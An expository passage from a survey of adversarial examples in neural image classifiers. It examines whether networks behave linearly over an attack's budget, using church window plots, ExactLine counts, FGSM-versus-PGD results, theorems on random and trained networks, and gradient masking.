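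Warde-Farley and Goodfellow added a second dimension in 2016. Their maps, known as church window plots, show a network's decisions on a square around an image. One axis is the direction of the gradient attack, and the other is a random direction at right angles to it. Each point is an altered image, coloured white if the network gives it the same class as the original, and in a different shade for each other class. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, reprint a set of these maps for randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional network. They observe that the boundaries are approximately straight lines within the attack budget. Goodfellow also showed maps of random cross-sections in his lecture and commented that adversarial examples are not noise.

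The maps are good evidence against scattered pockets, which would appear as specks. They are weaker evidence for claim 2, because they show which class scores highest but not by how much. A network with margin m and one with margin m³ have identical maps, though at most one of them can be linear. A straight boundary therefore doesn't show that the scores change at a steady rate as the input approaches it.

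The random axis is also unlikely to reveal curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random direction has only about 1/55 of its length along any one fixed direction. If the margin curves strongly along one direction and not at all along the others, its average curvature along a random direction is 1/3,072 of its curvature along that one. A boundary could therefore bend sharply in a few directions and still look straight in almost every map.

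### An exact test along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) replaced plots with an exact method called ExactLine. It finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a piecewise-linear network passes from one affine piece to the next.

ExactLine follows the line through the network one layer at a time. A layer that only computes weighted sums keeps a straight line straight, so it adds no breaks. At a ReLU layer, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate along the line and can cross zero at most once. If unit i receives Qᵢ at one end and Rᵢ at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction

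$$\alpha_i = \frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}$$

of the way along, and every αᵢ between 0 and 1 marks a break. Between two breaks no unit switches, so the layer's output traces another straight segment. ExactLine then treats each of these segments as a new line for the next layer and maps any new breaks back to the original line in proportion.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network of two ReLU units that assesses a loan applicant. They follow the line from an applicant aged 20 with an income of $30,000 to one aged 30 with $50,000. The input to one unit rises from −1 to 2, so it switches on a third of the way along. The input to the other falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two changes divide the line into three pieces.

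The calculation is feasible because it covers only a line. A layer with d ReLU units has up to 2ᵈ on/off combinations, and an exact analysis of every direction may have to consider them all. A line passes through far fewer, at most on the order of dˡ in a network with l ReLU layers. ExactLine analyzed networks with more than 60,000 units in seconds, but it needed over an hour for large ImageNet networks, which include very large max-pooling operations.

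To test the linear explanation, Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to count the linear pieces along the lines from test images to their FGSM examples, using attacks that had changed the network's classification. They compared the number of pieces per unit of distance with the number for a random change of the same size. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, the line to the FGSM example, which the network classified as a cat, had about 213 pieces per unit of distance, while the random line had about 129.

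They repeated this with ordinarily trained networks and with networks trained for robustness using either PGD adversarial training or DiffAI. DiffAI trains a network on computed bounds that cover every input within the budget. The table gives medians.

| Training | FGSM pieces ÷ random pieces, MNIST | FGSM pieces ÷ random pieces, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network's pieces ÷ this network's, MNIST | Ordinary network's pieces ÷ this network's, CIFAR-10 |
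|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 | | |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The last two columns compare networks along their FGSM directions; random directions gave similar ratios.

For ordinary networks, the difference between the two directions was less consistent on MNIST, where the random line had at least as many pieces as the other line for about a quarter of the digits.

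Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions. But extra crossings in the FGSM direction may be a side effect of the mechanism in Goodfellow and colleagues' dot-product argument. A unit switches when its input crosses zero, and pixel changes that line up with the unit's weights move that input much further than random changes do. FGSM cannot line up with every unit at once, but it should line up with many of those that matter most to the loss, and so cause more crossings than random changes.

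On CIFAR-10, robust training hardly changed the ratio, which was slightly higher for the PGD-trained network than for the ordinary one. This makes the count harder to interpret, because robust training should remove the extra pieces in the FGSM direction if they were a cause of vulnerability.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. The DiffAI networks fit this conclusion well, with about a third as many pieces as ordinary networks. PGD training reduced the count on CIFAR-10 but increased it on MNIST. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or a third factor causes both.

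### Many pieces, or very different slopes

Sotoudeh and Thakur write that for the linear explanation to hold, the gradient only has to stay reasonably constant along the line from the original image to the FGSM example; the two need not share a single linear region. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece of that line and averaged the differences, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was over 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

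The figure is large, but the effect of a step does not depend on the whole gradient. If an attack moves the image from x to x + η, the change in the margin is

$$m(x+\eta) - m(x) = \int_0^1 \eta^\top \nabla m(x + t\eta)\, dt$$

The integral adds up the slope along the path from the original image at t = 0 to the altered one at t = 1. Only the gradient's component along η contributes to ηᵀ∇m, so the rest of the gradient can change by any amount without affecting the result.

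A small made-up network shows how far apart the two can be. Take a 28-by-28 image, and let L be the sum of the changes to the 392 pixels in its left half and R the sum for the right half. Let the drop in margin be

$$D = 0.01\,(L + R) + 0.025\,\mathrm{ReLU}(L - 0.001) - 0.025\,\mathrm{ReLU}(R - 0.001)$$

At the original image both ReLU units are off, and D rises at a rate of 0.01 for every pixel. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raises every pixel by 0.1, and the tangent plane predicts that the margin will drop by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. Both units switch on almost immediately, which changes the rate to 0.035 for each left pixel and −0.015 for each right pixel. Each entry of the gradient has changed by 0.025, or 250% of its original value, and half the signs have reversed. The cosine between the old and new gradients is 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Yet the margin still drops by exactly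 0.784, because L and R stay equal along the path and the two ReLU terms cancel.

This network is exactly linear along the FGSM path but far from linear elsewhere in the budget. Raising only the left half lowers the margin by 1.372, compared with the 0.392 predicted by the tangent plane. If the margin starts at 0.5, FGSM succeeds, as the linear explanation predicts. If it starts at 1, FGSM fails even though the image is vulnerable. An attacker who recomputed the gradient along the way could find the better direction.

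A trained network is unlikely to have such a neat cancellation. The example shows only that FGSM can either succeed or fail when the gradient changes by 250%. The images Sotoudeh and Thakur selected are also evidence of this, since FGSM had succeeded on every line they measured.

The figure could also reflect changes in the gradient's length. If the error is the length of the difference between two gradients divided by the length of the starting one, a change in direction alone can produce at most 200%, when the gradient reverses completely. An average above 250% means the gradients along the path were on average at least 1.5 times as long as the starting one. If they were gradients of the loss, they could have grown because, as noted earlier, the loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and steep near the boundary. In that case, even an exactly linear classifier would have an error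 far above 250% if it was confident at the starting point. If the error is instead an average of percentage errors over separate pixels, a few pixels with starting values near zero could account for most of it.

In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the average gradient along a line could be estimated from far fewer samples than the line had linear pieces. They used *integrated gradients*, a method that explains a network's output by adding up the gradients along a line from a black image to the photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. About 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact sum, leaving out the few images that needed more than 1,000. That is 19 to 52 times as many pieces as samples needed. This doesn't show that the networks are nearly linear, because relatively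 few samples can also be enough to estimate the average when the slopes vary. FGSM also uses only one gradient, and the lines from black are much longer than an attack.

A direct test of claim 2 along the attack path would compare the actual drop in margin with the predicted one:

$$r = \frac{m(x) - m(x+\eta)}{\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_1}$$

Here η is the FGSM step computed from the margin. An r near 1 means the tangent plane predicts the total drop in the margin accurately, and an r well below 1 means the step lowers the margin less than predicted. An r far above 1 means the attack works mainly because of curvature. For the margin 1 − 0.1t − 2t², the predicted drop is 0.1 and the actual drop is 2.1, so r is 21. In the left-and-right example, r is 1.

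Computing r takes one gradient and two evaluations of the network, so it is feasible for very large models. But r does not measure linearity in the rest of the budget, where the best available check is a stronger attack. In the left-and-right example, FGSM achieves 57% of the largest possible drop. If r were close to 1 for most test images, and FGSM achieved nearly as large a drop as PGD, claim 2 would be well supported at that budget. If r were close to 1 but PGD achieved a much larger drop, the network would be linear only along the path.

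### Flat boundaries and the advantage of many steps

An attack depends on the shape of the class boundary as well as on the slope of the scores. Suppose the attacker has a 2-norm budget and the boundary lies straight ahead of the image at distance r₀. If the boundary is flat, the point straight ahead is the closest. If it curves, a point slightly to the side is closer only when the boundary bends around the image more tightly than a circle of radius r₀ centred on the image. So if the gradient at the image points straight at the boundary, moderate curvature doesn't make any nearby direction better than the gradient direction.

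Pal and Vidal analyse a game in which an attacker and a defender each add a change of length at most ε to the image. They assume that the boundary is flat within 2ε of the image, and prove that the attacker can then do no better than the fast gradient method, the 2-norm version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε along the gradient. This holds against any defence of that kind, including none. If the assumption is right for a trained network, PGD should have no advantage over one step of the same length.

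They give two reasons for accepting the assumption. The first is the church window plots, along with work by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues that linked the linearity hypothesis to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. The second is that a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, and the corners where they meet take up no volume, so images hardly ever lie on one. But the assumption requires images to be well away from the corners, and the set of points within 2ε of a corner does have volume. When a short line crosses many linear regions, most images may well be close to a corner.

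Their experiments let the reader check the assumption. Pal and Vidal trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, which it did with 99.9% accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient method and with ten rounds of PGD, using the same 2-norm budget. For each attack, they reported the network's accuracy and the accuracy when the tangent plane at each original digit replaces the network.

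| Attack | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy the tangent planes predict |
|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient method) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Ten steps (PGD) | 47.7% | 85.6% |

The tangent planes overestimate the damage from one step and underestimate the damage from PGD. They predict that one step will fool the network on 51.7% of the digits, but it does so on 37.0%. They predict that PGD's changes will fool it on 14.4%, but the actual figure is 52.3%. On at least 37.9% of the digits, then, PGD fooled the network with a change that the tangent plane predicted would fail. The predicted rate for one step is close to PGD's actual rate, but this is probably luck, because most of PGD's successes are of this kind.

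This result is the most direct evidence here against claim 2 as a statement about the whole budget. It is much weaker evidence against the gradient's usefulness, since a single step still caused about 71% as many errors as PGD. Pal and Vidal's PGD was also crude, because each round took a step of the full length ε and then rescaled the total change to that length. A finer search might have found more errors and widened the gap. The result also comes from only one network on one easy task, with one budget.

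The pattern in the tangent planes' predictions holds more generally. Pal and Vidal repeated the experiment for all 45 pairs of digits and all 45 pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They reported only the tangent-plane accuracies, so we can't tell from these runs which attack fools the networks more often. On the digits, the tangent planes predicted errors on an average of 46.7% of images for the one-step attack and 28.1% for PGD. On the clothing, the figures were 52.6% and 25.3%. PGD therefore moved images in directions that differed substantially from the original gradient on these tasks too.

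Large budgets can hide the difference between one-step and multi-step attacks. In the MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM alone lowered accuracy so much that PGD could lower it hardly any further. The comparison is most informative at budgets where one step fools the network on only some images. It also helps to compare the drop in margin, which can keep growing after accuracy reaches zero.

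### Photographs, transformers and text

These tests use small networks on images of digits and clothing and on tiny photographs. Claim 2 could be closer to the truth for large photographs under an invisible attack, because the budget is much smaller. For a fixed smooth network, the ratio of the curved part of a change to the linear part shrinks in proportion to ε. Going from the MNIST budget of 0.25 to the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used in their ImageNet example would reduce that ratio about 36-fold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used a very small budget when they found a link between gradient size and vulnerability. But a network trained on photographs may have far more curvature to begin with, so the smaller budget alone doesn't show that claim 2 is closer to the truth there.

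Apart from special cases, vision transformers have no linear regions to count, because two of their operations make their scores curve continuously. They cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other patch, which involves multiplying together quantities that all depend on the image. They also rescale signals by the signals' own spread. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest extending their method to smooth units such as tanh by approximating them with linear pieces, but the number of pieces would then depend partly on how fine the approximation is.

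The tangent error, the gradient cosine, the curvature and the ratio r all remain well defined for a transformer. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from design for claim 2 applies less directly to transformers than to ReLU or maxout networks, because much of a transformer's computation is not even piecewise linear. That does not by itself show that transformers are less linear over a short attack, because a smooth function with gentle curvature can have a smaller tangent error than a ReLU network with sharp corners.

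Text models also strain the linear approximation, because an attacker can't change a word gradually. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and swapping one word for another replaces the whole list at once. An attacker who uses the gradient at the original word is therefore estimating the effect of a large change.

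## What has been proved about gradient steps in nonlinear networks

No one can check a large trained network's tangent plane at every point within the perturbation budget. For networks with random weights, mathematicians can do the equivalent on paper by working out how most such networks behave. Since 2020, they have proved that a small step along the gradient reverses the output for a growing range of these networks. Because training starts from random weights, the theorems describe networks before training.

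Most of the theorems assume a network with a single output, f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The input is any fixed list of n numbers with a 2-norm of √n, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution whose variance keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The attacker has a 2-norm budget and moves along the gradient itself, not its signs. The theorems show that a change much shorter than √n reverses the output's sign. This is a result about sensitivity rather than mistakes in the usual sense, because a random network has not learned any classes.

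### Following the gradient continuously

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks in which every layer is far narrower than the one before. They proved that in most such networks, following the gradient for a distance of about 1, up to a logarithmic factor, changes the sign of the output. The attack is gradient flow, which amounts to PGD with infinitely small steps.

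The proof shows that the output at the starting input is at most about √(ln n), and that the gradient's norm exceeds some constant c everywhere within a distance proportional to √(ln n) of that input. The gradient stays this large because few strongly active units switch off over so short a distance, and a random layer with many inputs and few outputs can still produce every direction of output after a large share of its inputs have switched off. An attacker who keeps following the gradient downward therefore lowers the output by √(ln n) within a distance of √(ln n)/c.

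The proof depends only on the gradient's length, so the gradient may change direction along the way. The theorem therefore shows that the gradient is useful to an attacker who keeps recomputing it, but not that the network is nearly linear or that one step is enough.

### The two-layer proof

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough when the network has a single hidden layer of k units:

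$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, \psi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here ψ is the activation function, the wᵢ are random weight vectors of length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The proof has four steps.

1. The output has a size of about 1. Each unit receives wᵢ·x, which follows a standard normal distribution. The signs aᵢ are random, so the k terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √k, which the factor in front offsets.
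2. The gradient also has a length of about 1, for the same reason. It is the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢψ′(wᵢ·x), again divided by √k.
3. If the slope stayed constant, the output would reach zero after a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is about 1. The input has length √n, so the change needed is only about 1/√n of the input.
4. The gradient barely changes over that distance. For a smooth activation, the second derivative of f along a direction chosen in advance is about 1/n. Along the worst direction it is about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. Over a distance R the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√n, which is small as long as R is much less than √n.

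A short lemma bounds the error of the linear prediction for a step along the gradient. Let η be the change in output that the step would cause if f were linear. The actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length of the starting point. So if the gradient changes by at most a tenth, the output changes by at least 90% of the predicted amount.

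Step 4 fails for ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. Bubeck and colleagues instead bound how many units switch on or off. A unit switches only if the step changes its input by more than the input's original size. For a step of length R, the probability of this is at most about R√(2 ln n/n), so few units switch, and their contributions mostly cancel because they have random signs.

The same property lets an attacker use one direction for many inputs. Bubeck and colleagues note that in the ReLU case the attacker could step along the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, which does not depend on x. About half of the units are on at any input, so the slope along this direction is about 71% of the steepest slope.

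They describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues.

### Numbers for a 784-pixel input

In a very wide ReLU network with n = 784, the input has length 28, and the output's standard deviation and the gradient's typical length are both 0.71. Under the tangent-plane approximation, a gradient step of length 2 against the output's sign changes the output by 1.41, or two standard deviations. This step is 7% of the input's length and reverses the output's sign in about 95% of random networks. A step of the same length in a random direction reverses it in about 2%.

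A rough calculation also shows that the network is nearly linear over this step. About 2.3% of the units switch. By the end, the gradient has changed by about a fifth of its length, but the slope along the step has fallen by less than 5%. The ratio r of actual to predicted change is about 0.98. Most of the change in the gradient is at right angles to the step, where it doesn't affect the result.

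FGSM would also work here. The gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, so a step along their signs is about 80% as effective as an equally long step along the gradient. Changing every entry of the input by 0.09 in this way has the same effect as the step of length 2 along the gradient. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the input's length, √n, is 388, so a step of length 2 is 0.5% of that length.

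Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers on 10,000 pairs of network and input for each size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, they could always reverse the output by moving along the gradient. Deeper networks gave the same result only at larger sizes. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. For a ReLU network with 50 inputs, that is about twice the length of the input, so the perfect success rate alone does not show that small steps suffice. The better evidence is that the average step needed stayed roughly constant as the number of inputs grew.

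### More layers

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Layer widths no longer have to decrease with depth, but the narrowest layer must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width.

Their proof expresses the change in the gradient between two nearby points as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the units that switch in that layer, multiplied by the weights before and after it. The bound on each term must hold for every point the attacker could reach. This is easiest to prove at the narrowest layer so far, where those points occupy the fewest dimensions, so the proof proceeds from one such bottleneck to the next.

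One of their lemmas also gives the distance an attacker should need. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals the dot product of its gradient and the input, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. In a random network, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The distance at which the tangent plane reaches zero therefore has the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, and depth affects only how far from the input the tangent plane approximates the network well.

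The tangent plane can't be trusted to predict sign changes in extremely deep random networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with n inputs and at least n³ layers of suitable width is, with a probability of at least 90%, almost constant over all inputs of the same length. The output then has the same sign for all those inputs, even though the tangent plane at a typical input predicts a sign change within a distance of 2. For 784 inputs, n³ is about 480 million layers, so we can infer little from this about networks in use. But it does show that claim 2 can fail completely in a random network.

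The positive theorem is just as far from practical network sizes. Its proof raises the logarithm of the widest layer's width to an exponent that grows by 240 with each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, a widest layer of 1,000 units and the unspecified constant set to 1, the narrowest layer would need about 10²⁰¹ units. The theorem describes the limit of very wide networks, and the evidence that networks of ordinary size behave similarly comes from the experiments.

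### Linear only along the step

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed nearly all the conditions on width and activation. Every layer's width must grow without limit as n grows, but it can grow at any rate, so the result also covers exponentially wide networks, which the earlier theorems left out. The activation can be almost any nonconstant continuous function whose slope grows no faster than a power of its input.

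Montanari and Wu could drop these conditions because their result about linearity is weaker. They show only that the output changes linearly along the gradient, whereas Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues had shown that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around the input.

The gradient depends on the same random weights as the output, so one cannot treat it as a direction chosen in advance. The proof uses the fact that the hidden units depend on x only through the products wᵢ·x. The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x remain random and independent of those products, so redrawing them does not change the distribution. This gives the joint distribution of the output before and after the step. For a two-layer network, the output changes by almost exactly the step size times the average of (ψ′)², as the tangent plane predicts.

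This weaker linearity supports claim 3 for steps along the gradient, but it does not directly cover FGSM, whose step is about 37 degrees from the gradient in such a network. The stronger results apply to all directions, so they also cover FGSM.

Montanari and Wu also give an example in which the scale of the input matters. If every unit stays off until its input exceeds 1, and the image is so faint that no unit's input comes close to 1, small changes to the image do not affect the output.

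### Close to an error, with or without a useful gradient

A separate group of theorems relies on isoperimetry, the relation between the size of a region and the size of its boundary. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers a substantial share of the surface. If a classifier assigns a substantial share of such a sphere to each of two classes, almost every input is near the boundary between them, however the classifier works.

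If a sphere of radius 28 in 784 dimensions is divided into two classes of equal size, at least about 95% of its points lie within a distance of 2 of the other class. No equal division puts fewer points within that distance than a flat cut through the centre. The distance is the same as in the gradient calculation, but this isoperimetric argument does not identify which direction to move a point. The result also holds for a classifier that rounds its final output to +1 or −1, and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Montanari and Wu observe that the argument can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why FGSM finds them so easily.

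The isoperimetric theorems also assume that the inputs have a certain kind of distribution, typically uniform over a sphere, ball or cube. Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, because the vulnerability comes from the network. They consider this case more relevant because isoperimetry makes every classifier vulnerable, including people, while adversarial examples are puzzling because people can do the same task without being fooled.

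### Convolutional networks

Two recent results extend the theorems to random convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in the image. One relies on isoperimetry and the other on near-linearity.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies isoperimetry to rotations of a single input, so the proof needs no assumption about how images are distributed. Each position in an image holds a list of numbers, one per channel, such as red, green and blue. Rotating all these lists in the same way has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights the opposite way, and a random layer is equally likely to have either set of weights. The random network's output on a fixed image therefore has the same distribution as its output on a randomly rotated copy.

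For odd activations, where ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), negating the image negates the output, so each output sign occurs for half of the rotations. Isoperimetry implies that almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign, and a small rotation changes the image only slightly. The later layers can have any width and depth here. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth. Neither version shows how to find the adversarial example.

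*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step of fixed length reverses the network's output with a probability of at least 95%. For inputs with few entries near zero, the step's length is about 1/√n of the input's, where n is the number of pixel values. This is close to the shortest possible, since reversing the output of even a random linear classifier usually requires a change of about that size.

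Daniely and Mehalel's proof follows the same plan as the two-layer one. The output is at most a constant a, the gradient is at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3, so moving against the gradient over that distance lowers the output by at least 4a/3, enough to change its sign. They then replace this path with a single step. The bound on the gradient's change is hard to prove because a convolutional layer reuses weights, so it has far fewer independent weights than a full matrix of the same size. They use a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into small independent blocks, then bound how much each block can stretch a signal.

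Both convolutional results fit colour photographs poorly. Daniely's bound on the distance shrinks as the number of input channels grows, and a colour photograph has only three. His ReLU version and the theorem of Daniely and Mehalel both require the number of channels, including in the input, to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of positions.

The conditions of the random-network theorems are as follows.

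| Theorem | Architecture and width | Activation | What reverses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth, each layer far narrower than the last | ReLU | Following the gradient continuously |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, width less than exponential in n; for ReLU, also somewhat more units than inputs | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
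| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, fixed depth, all widths growing at any rate | Almost any | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional; with odd activations, only the first layer has to be | Odd, or ReLU at fixed depth | A nearby point, with no method for finding it |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, channels not growing too fast between layers | Twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU | One gradient step |

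### What carries over to trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour they start with, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In a random network, the units switch on or off at unrelated points and with unrelated signs, so their effects on the slope average out. Training can lead many units to respond to the same pattern, and if they then switch together, the slope can change abruptly.

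In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham scaled MNIST digits to a length of 28 and trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 units per hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This is about the distance expected for random networks, but the attack took many steps, so it does not test whether the trained networks were nearly linear.

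The theorems about trained networks rely instead on the implicit bias of training, which is the tendency of gradient methods to settle on particular kinds of network among the many that fit the training set. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi and colleagues (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow with a logistic or exponential loss. If training classifies every example correctly, it tends towards a network that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any network with the largest margin for the size of its weights must meet. Vardi and colleagues proved that, in the settings they study, every network that meets these conditions is vulnerable to small changes to its input, although a robust network of the same kind exists.

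The proof requires strong assumptions about the data. The training inputs have length √n and are nearly at right angles to each other, and there can be at most about √n of them. For 784-pixel images, that limit is 28, while MNIST has 60,000 training digits. A robust network is possible because inputs at right angles lie about 1.4√n apart, so a network can classify all of them correctly under any change much shorter than √n.

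The KKT conditions explain why training does not find that network. They make the weights of each hidden unit a weighted sum of the training inputs that switch it on:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Here vⱼ is the unit's output weight, yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ (+1 or −1), and no λᵢ is negative. The vector u is the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. When the inputs are at right angles, moving an image along u raises the input to every unit with a positive output weight and lowers it for every unit with a negative one. Both changes can only raise f, and moving the opposite way can only lower it. Every training example contributes, so with N examples the distance needed is roughly proportional to √(n/N), which is well below √n when N is large.

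Because the direction u is the same for every image, the mechanism makes the network vulnerable even if the gradient varies and a single step along the gradient at the image fails.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for data in clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. Training leads to networks that classify new examples well but are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though robust networks exist. The result holds for networks of any width once the training loss is small enough, and a single perturbation works against all the networks that satisfy the KKT conditions.

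*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed et al., 2023) assumes instead that all the data lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. It proves that standard training leaves the network with large gradients perpendicular to that subspace, so small changes in those directions can make it misclassify an input.

Here some of the initial randomness survives training, because each update changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, which lies in the subspace containing the training data. The part of the weights perpendicular to this subspace keeps its random starting values. The enlarged images with copied pixels are an example. Melamed and colleagues also prove that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can make the network more robust in these perpendicular directions.

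All three results concern networks with one hidden layer. In an August 2025 review of related work, Daniely also described the theorems on trained networks as results for depth-two networks.

### How much of claims 2 and 3 is a theorem

Both claims have been proved for fully connected random networks of fixed depth, in the limit of many inputs and wide layers. For ReLU networks within certain width limits, Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues prove the strong form of claim 2, that the gradient is nearly constant in all directions over the distance an attack needs. Montanari and Wu remove those limits but prove claim 2 only along the gradient, which is enough for a gradient step to work. Both claims have also been proved for convolutional networks with smooth activations and enough channels. These results show that a nonlinear network can behave almost linearly over the length of an attack.

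For trained networks, the theorems prove vulnerability only in special cases, and they do not prove claim 2 or claim 3. The theorems about random networks may not describe trained networks well. On Pal and Vidal's trained network, PGD did clearly more damage than a single step of the same length. Training may have removed the network's initial near-linearity, or the theorems may not have applied even before training, because the network was too small or the budget too large. Running both attacks on the same network before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

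## Gradient masking and why a failed attack does not show robustness

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradient doesn't lead to its adversarial examples. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The paper's example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the class of the most similar training image. A tiny change to an image hardly ever changes which training image is most similar, so there is no gradient to follow. Yet adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

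In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) distinguishes gradient masking from robustness geometrically. Making a network more robust moves the class boundary further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary where it was and turns the gradient away from it. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree.

Masking is also different from nonlinearity. The curved margin 1 − 0.1t − 2t² had a useful gradient, but the loss gradient can be useless even when a network's margin is exactly linear. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by a factor of size 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 120, this factor is about 10⁻⁵². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in undefended classifiers of paper-ballot images. The classifiers often gave one class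 a probability of exactly 1, and limited floating-point precision made the gradients vanish. A different loss function solved the problem.

### A quantiser in front of a linear classifier

Take a grey image of 100 pixels, all with the value 0.55, and a classifier that picks a class by whether the mean pixel value is above 0.5. Then put a quantiser q in front of it, which rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.01. The score is

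$$s(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} q(x_i) - 0.5$$

and its sign gives the class. For the original image the score is 0.05.

A pixel at 0.55 can move by almost 0.005 in either direction without changing its rounded value. The score is therefore flat around the image, and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero everywhere else, except where a pixel lies exactly halfway between two rounded values. FGSM moves each pixel by ε times the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged. PGD also fails, even from a random starting point, because the gradient there is zero too.

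Yet lowering every pixel by 0.06, to 0.49, gives a score of −0.01 and flips the class. The tangent plane at the original image predicts no change, so it misses the entire 0.06 drop in the score. A linear function with a slope of 1/100 per pixel, the slope of the classifier without its quantiser, predicts the drop exactly. For any other change to this image, that function is wrong by at most 0.005, because rounding never moves a pixel further than that. The model is therefore almost exactly linear at the scale of the attack, even though linearising it at a point is useless.

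An attacker can recover the slope by measuring it over a longer distance. Lowering one pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.0001, and the ratio of the two changes is that pixel's weight. Adding random noise between −0.005 and 0.005 to every pixel and averaging the score over many draws also works, because the rounding errors cancel and the average score is exactly linear. Averaging the gradients at the noisy points does not help, because almost all of them are zero.

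With the quantiser, the model still has the weakness described in claim 1, where many small changes add up in a weighted sum. The quantiser stops FGSM from exploiting this weakness but hardly reduces it. The smallest budget that flips the class rises from just over 0.05 without the quantiser to about 0.055 with it.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three forms of gradient masking that follow from the design of a defence, rather than masking that a network learns during training.

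*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. The quantiser is an example. Some researchers had proposed nearly the same thing as a real defence, storing each pixel with fewer bits before classification. Others compressed the image or rebuilt it from patches of clean images. The strongest of these transformations had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its designers' tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%.

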